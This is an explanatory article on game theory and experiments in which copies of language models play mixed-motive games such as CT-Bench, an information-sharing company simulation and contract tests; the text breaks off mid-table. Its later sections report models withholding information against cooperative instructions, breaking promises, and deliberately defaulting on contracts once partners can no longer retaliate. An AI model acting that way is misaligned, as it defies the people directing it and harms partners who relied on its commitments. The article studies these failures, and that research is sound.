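# Cooperation Between Copies: Interdependence, Asymmetry and Defection in Self-Play Games Between Identical AI Models

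## Mixed-motive games and what self-play means

Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems often have language models play games. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but each wants the better price. Experimenters often use the same model for every player, which is called self-play. For example, in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a trading game called CT-Bench and paired each of six models only with a copy of itself.

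If the two copies cooperate, the model might be one that would treat any partner decently. It might also have done well only because its partner made the same choices, in which case it could fare badly, or behave badly, with a different partner. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a little game theory and careful use of the term "self-play".

### One prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that made it famous. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for confessing. Each suspect does better by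 confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep silent.

Points are easier to work with than prison terms, so the version below uses them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this version. The first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row, and the second goes to the partner.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
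|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating costs a player 1 point and hands the partner 2. To defect is to take the selfish action at the partner's expense.

This table illustrates most of the basic vocabulary of game theory. The *players* are the two who choose. A *payoff* is the number a player receives, which represents whatever that player is trying to get more of. A language model receives its payoffs as text in a prompt, so experimenters have to find out whether it really tries to maximise them. A *strategy* is a complete rule for playing that specifies what to do in every situation that could arise, with a probability for each action if the player randomises.

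A player's *best response* is the action that earns the most given what the others do. Defecting is the best response if the partner cooperates, because it earns 3 instead of 2, and also if the partner defects, because it earns 1 instead of 0. This makes defection *dominant*, meaning that it earns more than the alternative whatever the partner does, so a player can choose it without predicting the partner's choice.

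A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 point to 0. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be one, since both players would go from 1 point to 2. *Welfare* is the sum of all players' payoffs. It is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both do, so a player who defects on a cooperator gains one point but lowers welfare by one. Welfare ignores distribution, so a total of 3 counts the same whether one player holds all of it or the two share it equally.

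### Four other games

The prisoner's dilemma isolates the problem of temptation. The players know which outcome would suit them both, but each gains by departing from it. Other standard games isolate different problems.

In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both do best if they hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. A hunter who is sure the other will hunt the stag has no reason to switch to hares, so the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

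In *chicken*, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. To avoid one, at least one driver has to swerve, and the payoffs do not determine which.

In *Battle of the sexes*, one member of a couple prefers a prize fight and the other a ballet, but both would rather attend either event together than spend the evening apart. They agree that they should coordinate but disagree about which event to choose.

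In a *public goods game*, each member of a group may pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and then divides equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. With three players and the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues chose, each player earns 1.5 if all pay and 1 if none do. A player who pays nothing while the other two pay earns 2, which creates an incentive to free-ride.

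Defection is dominant only in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. These are social dilemmas in the strict sense, because each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Stag hunt, chicken and battle of the sexes each have two stable outcomes, and the players have to coordinate on one of them. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that this difference affects what communication can achieve. In stag hunt, if a player announces "stag" and is believed, stag becomes the best choice for both, so the announcement is credible. In chicken, a driver who announces "straight" may meet an opponent who pretends not to have heard, so the driver needs a way to commit, such as visibly giving up the ability to steer. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, and defecting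 still gives the higher payoff.

### Repetition and the last round

The games so far have been one-shot, meaning the players meet only once. When a game is repeated, players can use strategies that depend on earlier rounds. A player can reward cooperation or punish defection in the next round, and a partner who expects this has a reason to cooperate.

The reason to cooperate can disappear if everyone knows when the game ends. Take ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above. In round ten there are no later rounds to protect, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they defect there too, since cooperating would not earn them cooperation in round ten. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, runs back to round one. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it holds in full only if each player knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows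 it, and so on through as many layers as there are rounds. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not simply defect for a hundred rounds. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of their report and suggested that people cannot reason backwards through so long a game.

An uncertain ending removes the difficulty. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that both players use a strategy that Nash described in the same comments and later writers named GRIM, which cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. A player who keeps cooperating with GRIM can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects now gets 3 points this round and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is ½ or more, so with these payoffs cooperation between self-interested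 players can be an equilibrium even in a game that lasts only two rounds on average.

In a repeated game, cooperation is only one of many equilibria. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing alone, however long the game goes on. Repetition makes cooperation possible between selfish players but doesn't guarantee it, and which equilibrium a pair reaches depends on the strategies the two players bring.

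### Axelrod's tournaments and cooperative AI

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied that last point experimentally. Around 1980 he invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against one another. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. In the first tournament, each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, which drew 63 strategies and hid the length of the matches so that no program could exploit a known last round.

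Tit-for-tat won partly because of the opponents it faced. Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code of the second tournament and replayed it 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the replays and a rival by Otto Borufsen in about 31%. When they added strategies from later decades, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat. A strategy's tournament score depends on its opponents as well as on the strategy itself, and Axelrod's programs at least faced a variety of opponents.

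Each program played fifteen matches in the first tournament, one of them against a copy of itself. That match alone would have been a poor guide to a program's strategy. For example, it could not distinguish tit-for-tat from a program that always cooperates, because both cooperate with a copy in every round. Their scores differ against a partner that always defects. Over ten rounds at the payoffs above, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine, which earns it 9 points, while the unconditional cooperator earns none.

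Researchers in several branches of computer science worked on cooperating machines for decades before the work had a common name. In their 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues proposed "cooperative AI" as the name for AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They distinguished it from aligning a single system with its user, which they called vertical coordination because the user's wishes have priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with horizontal coordination, between parties whose preferences all count, so it gives more attention to bargaining, trust and credible promises.

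The agenda also criticized machine learning's priorities. The field's most famous successes were in chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are rare. When two players with two actions each rank the possible outcomes, 144 distinct games can arise, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet when Dafoe and colleagues counted citations to multi-agent research, roughly 10 to 15% of those in machine-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Two of the agenda's authors presented it in December 2020 at the *Cooperative AI* workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation.

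The Cooperative AI Foundation later published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts failures in multi-agent systems by the agents' goals. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents want the same thing and conflict if they want different things. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, as when pricing programs that ought to compete keep prices high together. So a high rate of cooperation is not good in itself. According to Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, evaluators also have to ask who benefits and who is made worse off.

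### Self-play for training and self-play for testing

Hammond and colleagues also object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact with one another. Self-play looks like an easy remedy because anyone with one model can use it as both players, but the term covers two different activities.

"Self-play" can refer to a way of training a model or a way of testing it. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the training version, in which an agent competes against copies of itself and refines its strategy by trial and error. In SPIRAL, a recent example, two language-model players compete in win-or-lose language games while training keeps updating the model's parameters, so the opponent improves along with the learner. In tests such as CT-Bench, the experimenter has two copies play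 each other and records what happens, but the model learns nothing lasting from the games. Below, "self-play" on its own means the test, and "self-play training" means that the model also learns.

Training against copies has worked very well in two-player games of pure conflict, and Hammond and colleagues explain why. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. If training against a copy produces such a strategy, it will also hold up against strangers. Mixed-motive games lack this guarantee. In battle of the sexes, for example, always going to the prize fight is one player's half of an equilibrium, but with a partner who always goes to the ballet, it leaves both players worse off than if they had gone to either event together.

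Testing against copies raises a separate difficulty because replacing one self-playing model with another changes both the player and its partner, and an experimenter cannot tell from the score which change made the difference. Two copies share the same parameters, but each sees the game from its own position, and they can act differently even in identical positions because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that in the running example, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model cooperates with probability *p* and its partner independently cooperates with probability *q*. The model's average payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*, because its partner's cooperation adds 2 points and its own subtracts 1. Against any partner whose behaviour is fixed, a model therefore scores lower the more it cooperates. In self-play, *q* equals *p*, so the payoff becomes 1 + *p* and a model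 scores higher the more it cooperates, even though the incentives within the game have not changed. A model that always cooperates gets the maximum self-play score of 2, but would get 0 against a defector.

Cross-play, which is play between different models or between separately trained versions of one model, breaks the link between *p* and *q*. Tewolde and colleagues use the term for a design that includes every possible match-up among their models. Both self-play and cross-play have counterparts outside the laboratory. Software is easy to copy, and developers spread the cost of training a model over what may be millions of running instances, some of which will meet. A marketplace for AI agents of the kind Tewolde describes would also bring together agents from different providers, serving users with different goals, and its operator may have little control over what the agents try to achieve.

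## Interdependence and asymmetry: how much each player needs the other

A player who can do well alone has less reason to make a deal than a player who would get nothing without one. *Interdependence* is the degree to which each player's result depends on what the other does. Experimenters can set it by choosing the payoffs or each player's starting resources, then test whether a model behaves differently when its result depends more on its partner.

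### Reading dependence off a payoff table

The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed interdependence theory in books published in 1959 and 1978 to explain how people affect one another in relationships and groups. The theory considers people's situation as well as their characters. The *degree of dependence* is how much one person's results depend on another person. *Mutuality of dependence* is how equally two people depend on each other. Unequal dependence gives one side power. *Feeling low and unhappy together?*, a study of couples, explains that the more A depends on B, the more control B has over A. *Correspondence of interests* is the extent to which what is good for one person is also good for the other. *Fostering Attachment Security* gives the example of a couple in which one partner prefers cooking and the other prefers washing the dishes, so both get what they want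 by dividing the chores.

Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, use the theory to measure dependence. Their method applies to the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2. A player averages 2.5 points when the partner cooperates and 0.5 when the partner defects. The 2-point difference is the partner's *fate control*, or control over someone else's results. The player's own choice matters less, since cooperating averages 1 point and defecting averages 2. This 1-point difference is *reflexive control*, or control over one's own results. *Behaviour control* is the power to make the other player want to change actions. It is zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever the partner does, but not in battle of the sexes, where each player wants to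 go wherever the other goes.

Wildschut and Insko then tested unequal power by having 398 students each make a single choice, some as individuals and others as members of a group. In the equal version, cooperating cost a player 20 points and gave the other player 40. In one unequal version, the weaker player could give only 20. In the other, both could give 40, but cooperating cost the stronger player 40 and the weaker player 20. Players competed more in the unequal versions, and the increase came from the stronger players.

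The stronger players may have competed more because they had less to gain from cooperating, rather than because power makes people ruthless. In both unequal versions, the stronger player gives up as many points by cooperating as it receives when the other side cooperates. Mutual cooperation therefore leaves the stronger player no better off than mutual defection, while the weaker player gains 20 points. These two explanations are also hard to tell apart in language models whenever one player doesn't need the other.

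### Colored Trails

*The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2004) introduced Colored Trails, a board game in which players' dependence on each other comes from what they own rather than from the numbers in a payoff table. Each player holds coloured chips and tries to reach a goal square. Moving onto a neighbouring square uses up one chip of that square's colour, and players can exchange chips.

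The experimenter can vary dependence in two ways. *Task dependence* arises when a player lacks chips that it needs and has to get them from someone else. *Reward dependence* arises when the scoring rule counts other players' results:

score = own points + *w* × (average of the other players' points)

When *w* is zero, players have no direct stake in how the others do. If agreements are also unenforceable and the game has a known end, self-interested players should never exchange chips, by the same backward induction that undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length.

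People didn't play that way. Grosz and colleagues had 208 computer science students play in groups of four. On one board, all four players needed a chip from somebody else. On another, one player could finish alone, and each of the other three needed a chip that only that player could provide. Among the students who could finish alone, 81% both gave and received chips and only 11% didn't trade at all. Reward dependence helped too. On the board where everyone needed help, with all chips visible, the average number of players who reached the goal rose from 2.4 to 3.3 with a *w* of just 0.1.

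Other students from the same population wrote programs to play the game, and the programs were much less helpful than the human players. In the self-sufficient role, 81% of the programs stayed idle. When four copies of one program played the board with the self-sufficient player, an average of 1.1 copies reached the goal, compared with 2.4 players in the human groups.

Grosz and colleagues also wrote agents with fixed degrees of generosity. On the board where everyone needed help, four copies of the most generous agent all reached the goal and averaged 237 points, while four copies of an agent that never gave away a chip all failed and averaged 36. The researchers then replaced one of the four generous agents with a student's program. The generous agents' average fell to 193, while the student programs averaged 151, up from 95 among their own copies. The generous agents' score therefore depended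 partly on who else was playing, although they still did far better than the agents that never gave.

People seem to bargain less selfishly on a game board than from a table of payoffs. In *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010) gave 32 people the same two-player bargaining problems. Half the participants saw a Colored Trails board and half saw a table of payoffs. One player proposed an exchange and the other accepted or refused. Proposers who used the table made the equilibrium offer, which was the most selfish one a rational responder would still accept, 57 times, compared with 13 times for those who used the board. Showing the payoffs to people who played on the board made no significant difference, so the board group wasn't being generous just because it couldn't see the numbers. The result may not hold for language models, which read both a board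 and a table as text, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's behaviour in a payoff table will carry over to a game with tasks and resources.

Gal and colleagues also recorded what each player would score without a deal, which economists call the player's *outside option*. In the unequal games that follow, the outside option is the main source of bargaining power.

### The boards of CT-Bench

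Wyse and colleagues reduced Colored Trails to two players, Red and Blue, on a four-by-four board. Both start on a green square in the top-left corner and try to reach another green square in the bottom-right corner. Of the other 14 squares, seven are red and seven are blue, which allows 3,432 layouts. Each player starts with 14 chips of its own color and 2 green ones. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left over, but scores nothing if it doesn't get there.

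The shortest route takes six moves, three across and three down. A player who takes it uses six of their 16 chips and scores 70 points: 20 for finishing and 50 for the ten chips left over. If both players do this, they score 140 together, which is the maximum on every board. Trading can't raise that maximum, because a leftover chip is worth 5 points to either player who finishes. Trading can only help a stuck player reach the goal or save a player a detour.

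A program sorted the layouts by whether each player could finish using only its own chips, and the researchers drew 80 boards from the three resulting types.

| Board type | Boards | Who can finish alone | Red's outside option | Blue's outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Both | 70 | 70 |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Red | 70 | 0 |

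The independent boards are for checking that a model can follow the rules and walk to the goal. On the mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other, so neither can threaten to finish alone. On the asymmetric boards, Blue needs at least one red chip, while Red needs nothing from Blue. Red always has the stronger position, which makes the results easier to compare. In the older game's terms, CT-Bench varies only task dependence. It has no reward dependence, because neither player's score includes any part of the other's.

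The prompt lists a best route for each player and the chips it requires, so a model doesn't have to find its own way across the board. It also describes the model as a selfish agent that should cooperate only if doing so will "strictly benefit" it. Without that instruction, a model might help its partner out of general helpfulness, and the game would no longer test bargaining between self-interested players.

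### What one red chip is worth

A trade can leave both players better off than they would be alone, as in this invented example, which is not one of the benchmark's 80 boards. Red can reach the goal alone and score 70. Blue's route crosses one red square, so Blue scores nothing unless Red supplies a red chip. If Red accepts Blue's offer of two blue chips for one red, Red has 17 chips and Blue has 15. After six moves each, Red has 11 left and scores 75, while Blue has 9 left and scores 65.

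Several other prices would also get both players to the goal. To compare such outcomes, Wyse and colleagues use four measures:

- *Normalised joint reward* is the two scores added together and divided by 140. A value of 1 means that nothing went to waste.
- The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality. With two players, it is the difference between their scores divided by twice the sum, so it runs from 0 when they score the same to 0.5 when one of them has everything.
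- *Both finished* records whether both players reached the goal.
- *Both beat baseline* records whether each player scored more than its outside option.

Applied to the invented board, the measures come out as follows.

| What Blue pays for one red chip | Red | Blue | Joint reward | Gini | Both beat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Nothing (a gift) | 65 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.04 | No |
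| One chip | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Two chips | 75 | 65 | 1.00 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Eleven chips | 120 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.36 | Yes |

Blue can give Red at most eleven chips, ten blue and one green. Its outside option is zero, so giving up all eleven still leaves it better off than no deal. Red gains if it receives at least two chips. Both sides therefore gain if Blue gives Red two to eleven chips, and the exact number depends on how well each side bargains.

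Red gains nothing from the one-for-one swap, so a Red that follows its instructions should turn it down. Yet the swap looks ideal by most of these measures, because it wastes nothing and the players finish level. A model can therefore reach a perfect joint reward by ignoring the instruction to be selfish, or only half of that by following the instruction but missing a profitable deal. Only the last measure shows whether the players found a bargain that served both, and it doesn't distinguish a mild bargain from an extortionate one.

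### How six models played

The main experiments use a variant called Pay-for-Partner. Each player agrees to pay for a certain number of the other's moves onto squares of its own colour, and pays when the move comes rather than swapping chips in advance. Players can break these promises, and the benchmark includes contracts to deal with that, but the results below are averages over all 80 boards in games without contracts.

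| Model | Joint reward | Gini | Both finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Haiku-4.5 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 82% |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.15 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 43% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.23 | 44% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.26 | 26% |

On the asymmetric boards, no model ever got both players above their baselines. The figure is zero for all six.

For comparison, a pair of players who never cooperated would earn the full 140 points on the independent boards, half the maximum on the asymmetric ones and nothing on the mutually dependent ones. Their average joint reward would be 0.50, and both players would finish on 25% of boards. Qwen-3-30B's results are almost identical. Its copies averaged only 5.8 points each on the mutually dependent boards, where cooperation could have given each of them 70.

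Copies of GPT-4.1 averaged 60.9 points on the mutually dependent boards, so they could usually cooperate when both needed to. If they also played the independent boards perfectly, their overall joint reward of 0.72 implies an average of about 0.5 on the asymmetric boards, which is the score when Red walks to the goal and leaves Blue stranded. As Red, GPT-4.1 seems to have done roughly what the prompt told it to do with a partner it didn't need, and missed the deals that would have rewarded it for helping.

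The models at the top of the table fail in the opposite way. LLaMA Maverick got both players to the goal on 76 of the 80 boards, so at least 36 of those boards were asymmetric. Blue beat its baseline of zero every time it finished, but the two players never both beat their baselines, so Red made no profit on any of those asymmetric boards. By the same reasoning, Haiku-4.5 got Blue to the goal on at least 25 asymmetric boards without any gain for Red. Red may have agreed to help for nothing, or it may have made a better deal and never received what it was owed. In the version with ordinary chip trading, Wyse and colleagues found that both LLaMA models often made trades that didn't benefit them, and they attribute this to the models being too prosocial for their selfish instructions. The best joint rewards in the table are therefore poor evidence of bargaining skill.

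The rules of Pay-for-Partner also partly explain the zero. In ordinary chip trading, Red can profit without changing its route by keeping the extra blue chips. In Pay-for-Partner, Blue can repay Red only by covering Red's moves onto blue squares. To profit on the invented board, Red would have to leave its all-red route for one that crosses at least two blue squares, and let Blue cover them. But the prompt shows Red a route on which it needs nothing from Blue, so a model has to work out the new route and the deal together.

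With ordinary trading, both players beat their baselines on an average of 20% of the asymmetric boards, which fits this explanation. The rate was 42% for LLaMA Maverick and 40% for Qwen-3-235B, and between 7% and 15% for the other four models. Models that never found a mutually profitable deal under the other rules found quite a few under these, so the zero doesn't show a general inability to bargain from unequal positions.

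These results also call for caution because most of the models played each board only once. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and its scores varied about twice as much between boards as between repeated games on the same board. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one model. Another reason is that all six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well find the deals that these missed.

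### Unwilling or incapable

Red may leave Blue stranded because it is unwilling to help or because it hasn't understood that helping would benefit it too. CT-Bench contains signs of the second problem. Wyse and colleagues reproduce a negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 on a mutually dependent board, where neither can finish alone. Blue works out that it lacks two red chips, then insists that it can reach the goal by a longer route, and Red agrees. The two copies eventually settle on a contract, but they negotiate it on the false premise that Blue could finish without one.

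One transcript can't show how common such mistakes are. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two causes by removing almost all conflict of interest. Ten copies of one model work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents start with 100 pieces of information spread among them, and each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its own copy.

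The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. In interdependence theory's terms, each agent has fate control over the others, and helping them doesn't affect its own earnings. The obvious best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes about two rounds, so ten agents working on two tasks each at a time should complete around 200 in 20 rounds. A simple script that follows this policy completed 204.

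The language models fell well short of that. Gemini-2.5-Pro came closest with 79% of the script's total, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but o3, a more capable model from the same company, reached only 17%. General ability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models in the study, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is still large enough to need explaining.

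To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of each exchange at a time. In the *auto-fulfil* condition, software answered every request truthfully, so an agent only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. A model that still did badly had a competence problem. In the *auto-request* condition, software sent every necessary request, and the agents had to decide whether to answer. The researchers treat a poor result here as a failure to cooperate. The percentages below are shares of the script's total.

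| Model | Normal play | Answers automated (tests competence) | Requests automated (tests cooperation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 76% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 26% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both did badly in normal play, but for different reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the other copies but was poor at completing its own work. When software guaranteed the answers, o3 worked almost perfectly, so it understood the tasks.

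Strong evidence suggests that o3 was unwilling to share information. The researchers searched the private thoughts that agents wrote each round for language about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found it in 39% of o3's thoughts and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game gave agents nothing to bargain for. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning can rationalise a choice rather than cause it. But a small payment also changed o3's behaviour. Its output rose from 34 tasks to 100 when agents earned a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information they shared.

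Unwillingness may not be the full explanation, even for o3. When software sent the requests, o3's agents submitted only 43% of the tasks for which they already held every piece, which other agents' silence can't explain. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt, with no bonus, also raised o3's output to 63 tasks. Part of the problem may have been turning a general instruction to cooperate into specific actions.

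The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues place in the same group. Its agents answered 95% of requests in normal play, and language about withholding or leverage appeared in only 0.1% of their thoughts. Yet their output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests for them. Unwillingness to share would not alone explain that drop. The agents may have had trouble handling the stream of incoming messages, which would make this at least partly a failure of competence.

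The two studies also differ in what counts as a failure. An o3 agent that withholds information is disobeying an instruction to help the group. A Red player that ignores Blue in CT-Bench may be obeying an instruction to be selfish, and fails only if it passes up a profit. Wyse and colleagues had the same model play both seats, so a missed deal could be the fault of the copy that didn't offer it or the copy that didn't accept it. An experimenter could adapt Yadav and colleagues' method by replacing Blue with a script that offers two chips for one on every asymmetric board under the ordinary trading rules. If Red refused, the experimenter could ask it to work out both final scores, to learn whether it had misjudged the offer or had understood the profit and turned it down.

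## The risk of defection and the agreements meant to contain it

Two players can both see that a deal would help them and still fail to make it, because one of them usually has to do their part first. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. Wyse and colleagues give the example of someone who pays a contractor for a house that will not be ready for over a year. Once the contractor has the money, the customer depends on the contractor's good faith. A customer who foresees this may never order the house, even though both sides would have gained.

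People reduce the risk of defection with reputations, contracts and courts. AI agents may lack even a stable reputation, since anyone can start a new copy or shut one down.

### Paying first

In ordinary CT-Bench trading, players swap chips on the spot. In the Pay-for-Partner variant, a player promises to pay but does so only when its partner makes the move. At that point, the game prompts the player to choose whether to honour its promise.

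On a mutually dependent board, where each player needs two chips from the other, a player can gain by breaking its promise. If both keep their promises and take a shortest route, each spends four chips on its own moves and two on its partner's, and each scores 70. If Red spends two chips on Blue's moves and Blue then refuses to do the same for Red, Blue spends only four chips and scores 80, while Red is stuck and scores 0 instead of 70.

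The order of the moves matters because a player can retaliate only while its partner still needs something. If Red is the last to need help, it can't punish Blue for refusing. If Red expects Blue to refuse, it gains nothing by helping Blue earlier, so two selfish players who think this way can both end with zero.

Some boards make defection safer for one player. If both squares next to the goal are blue, Red needs Blue's help to make its second-to-last move, and Blue may already have a clear path by then. Wyse and colleagues call this *bottleneck control*. Without a contract, players with this control broke their promises at the bottleneck about 30% of the time, no higher than the overall rate of 32%, so the models don't seem to have saved defection for when it was safest.

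### How often models broke their promises

The six models differed greatly in how often they kept their promises to their own copies. The table also compares their joint reward under immediate swaps and under Pay-for-Partner. All figures are for games without contracts.

| Model | Promises broken | Joint reward, immediate swaps | Joint reward, Pay-for-Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4.5 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
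| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The two models that broke the fewest promises did better when they had to rely on promises, and the other four did worse. The pattern is loose, since LLaMA Scout broke about half its promises and lost almost nothing, but it fits the idea that delay mainly hurts players who can't trust each other.

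These percentages may include more than bad faith, because a promise counts as broken whenever the payment fails to arrive, even if the player has run out of the right chips. *Empty Commitments* (2026) draws on the philosophy of language for a similar distinction, in which a promise is defective from the start if the speaker can't keep it. Wyse and colleagues don't report how many promises were broken because the player lacked the chips. Running out should be rare for players who take direct routes, since each starts with 14 chips of its own colour and two shortest routes contain at most ten coloured squares in total. But a confused player can wander, or promise a colour it doesn't have.

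The prompt also tells each model to be selfish, and the game is played only once, so a player that no longer needs its partner follows the prompt by breaking its promise. Haiku-4.5's 1% defection rate is harder to explain this way, because each late payment loses the player 5 points and may bring nothing in return.

Other experiments also find that models break promises, but the ranking of models can change completely from one experiment to another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models that they had publicly announced an action in a one-shot group game, then let them choose freely. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. They departed from it 73% of the time when they could profit without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when the profit came at the group's expense. Most of the written reasoning showed no awareness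 of breaking a promise, although the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

A version of Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises of the nine models, at 29%, whereas Qwen-3-30B broke by far the most in CT-Bench. The two versions may differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat either result as a fixed trait. The promises also differed, because Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, and a model may treat an assigned promise as less binding than its own. *When Agents Lie* (2026) has models make their own promises in repeated games and adds a private planning stage to identify lies planned in advance.

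Newer models also defect when nobody enforces an agreement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models carry out eleven-week catering contracts, with payment and delivery in alternate weeks. They prompted each model to maximise its own utility. Each model's partner was a script that complied as long as the model did, so the results don't depend on how a second copy behaved.

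As the customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract in 90% of games. It still met its obligations on 83% of turns, because it typically paid until all the food had arrived and then skipped the last payment, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold. As the supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract in 42% of games. In one case, it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then stopped on purpose.

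Inability to comply explains little of this defection. A supplier scripted to comply failed in only 2.8% of games with the same contracts, and the models defected about as often when a contract was easy to keep as when it was hard. Instructions made much more difference. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to defect first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, defection fell to between 3% and 13%, and the models' profits fell too. The models could evidently keep a contract, but they treated an instruction to maximise utility as permission to break one.

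### Contracts that someone enforces

Wyse and colleagues also tested agreements that the players could not simply ignore. The two copies negotiate for up to eight turns before either one moves. If they reach a contract, it applies on top of Pay-for-Partner, so they can still make ordinary promises and break them. A separate language model, Qwen-3-235B, acts as a judge, and its role differs in each version.

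| Contract | What the players agree on | What the judge does | How the game enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded coverage | Who pays for which squares | Turns the deal into a structured list, which both players must approve | A program transfers the chip when the move comes; a player who can't pay scores zero |
| Natural-language coverage | Who pays for which squares | Reads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether it covers the move | A program transfers the chip if the judge says yes |
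| Points transfer | How many points, up to 20, a player gives its partner on reaching the goal | Turns the deal into a structured list, which both players must approve | A program transfers the points at the end |

The copies reached an agreement in 86% of games. The next table gives averages across the six models on all 80 boards, except that the third column covers only the asymmetric boards, where only Red can finish alone.

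| | Joint reward | Both finished | Both beat baseline | Ordinary promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Coded coverage | 0.89 | 79% | 6% | 29% |
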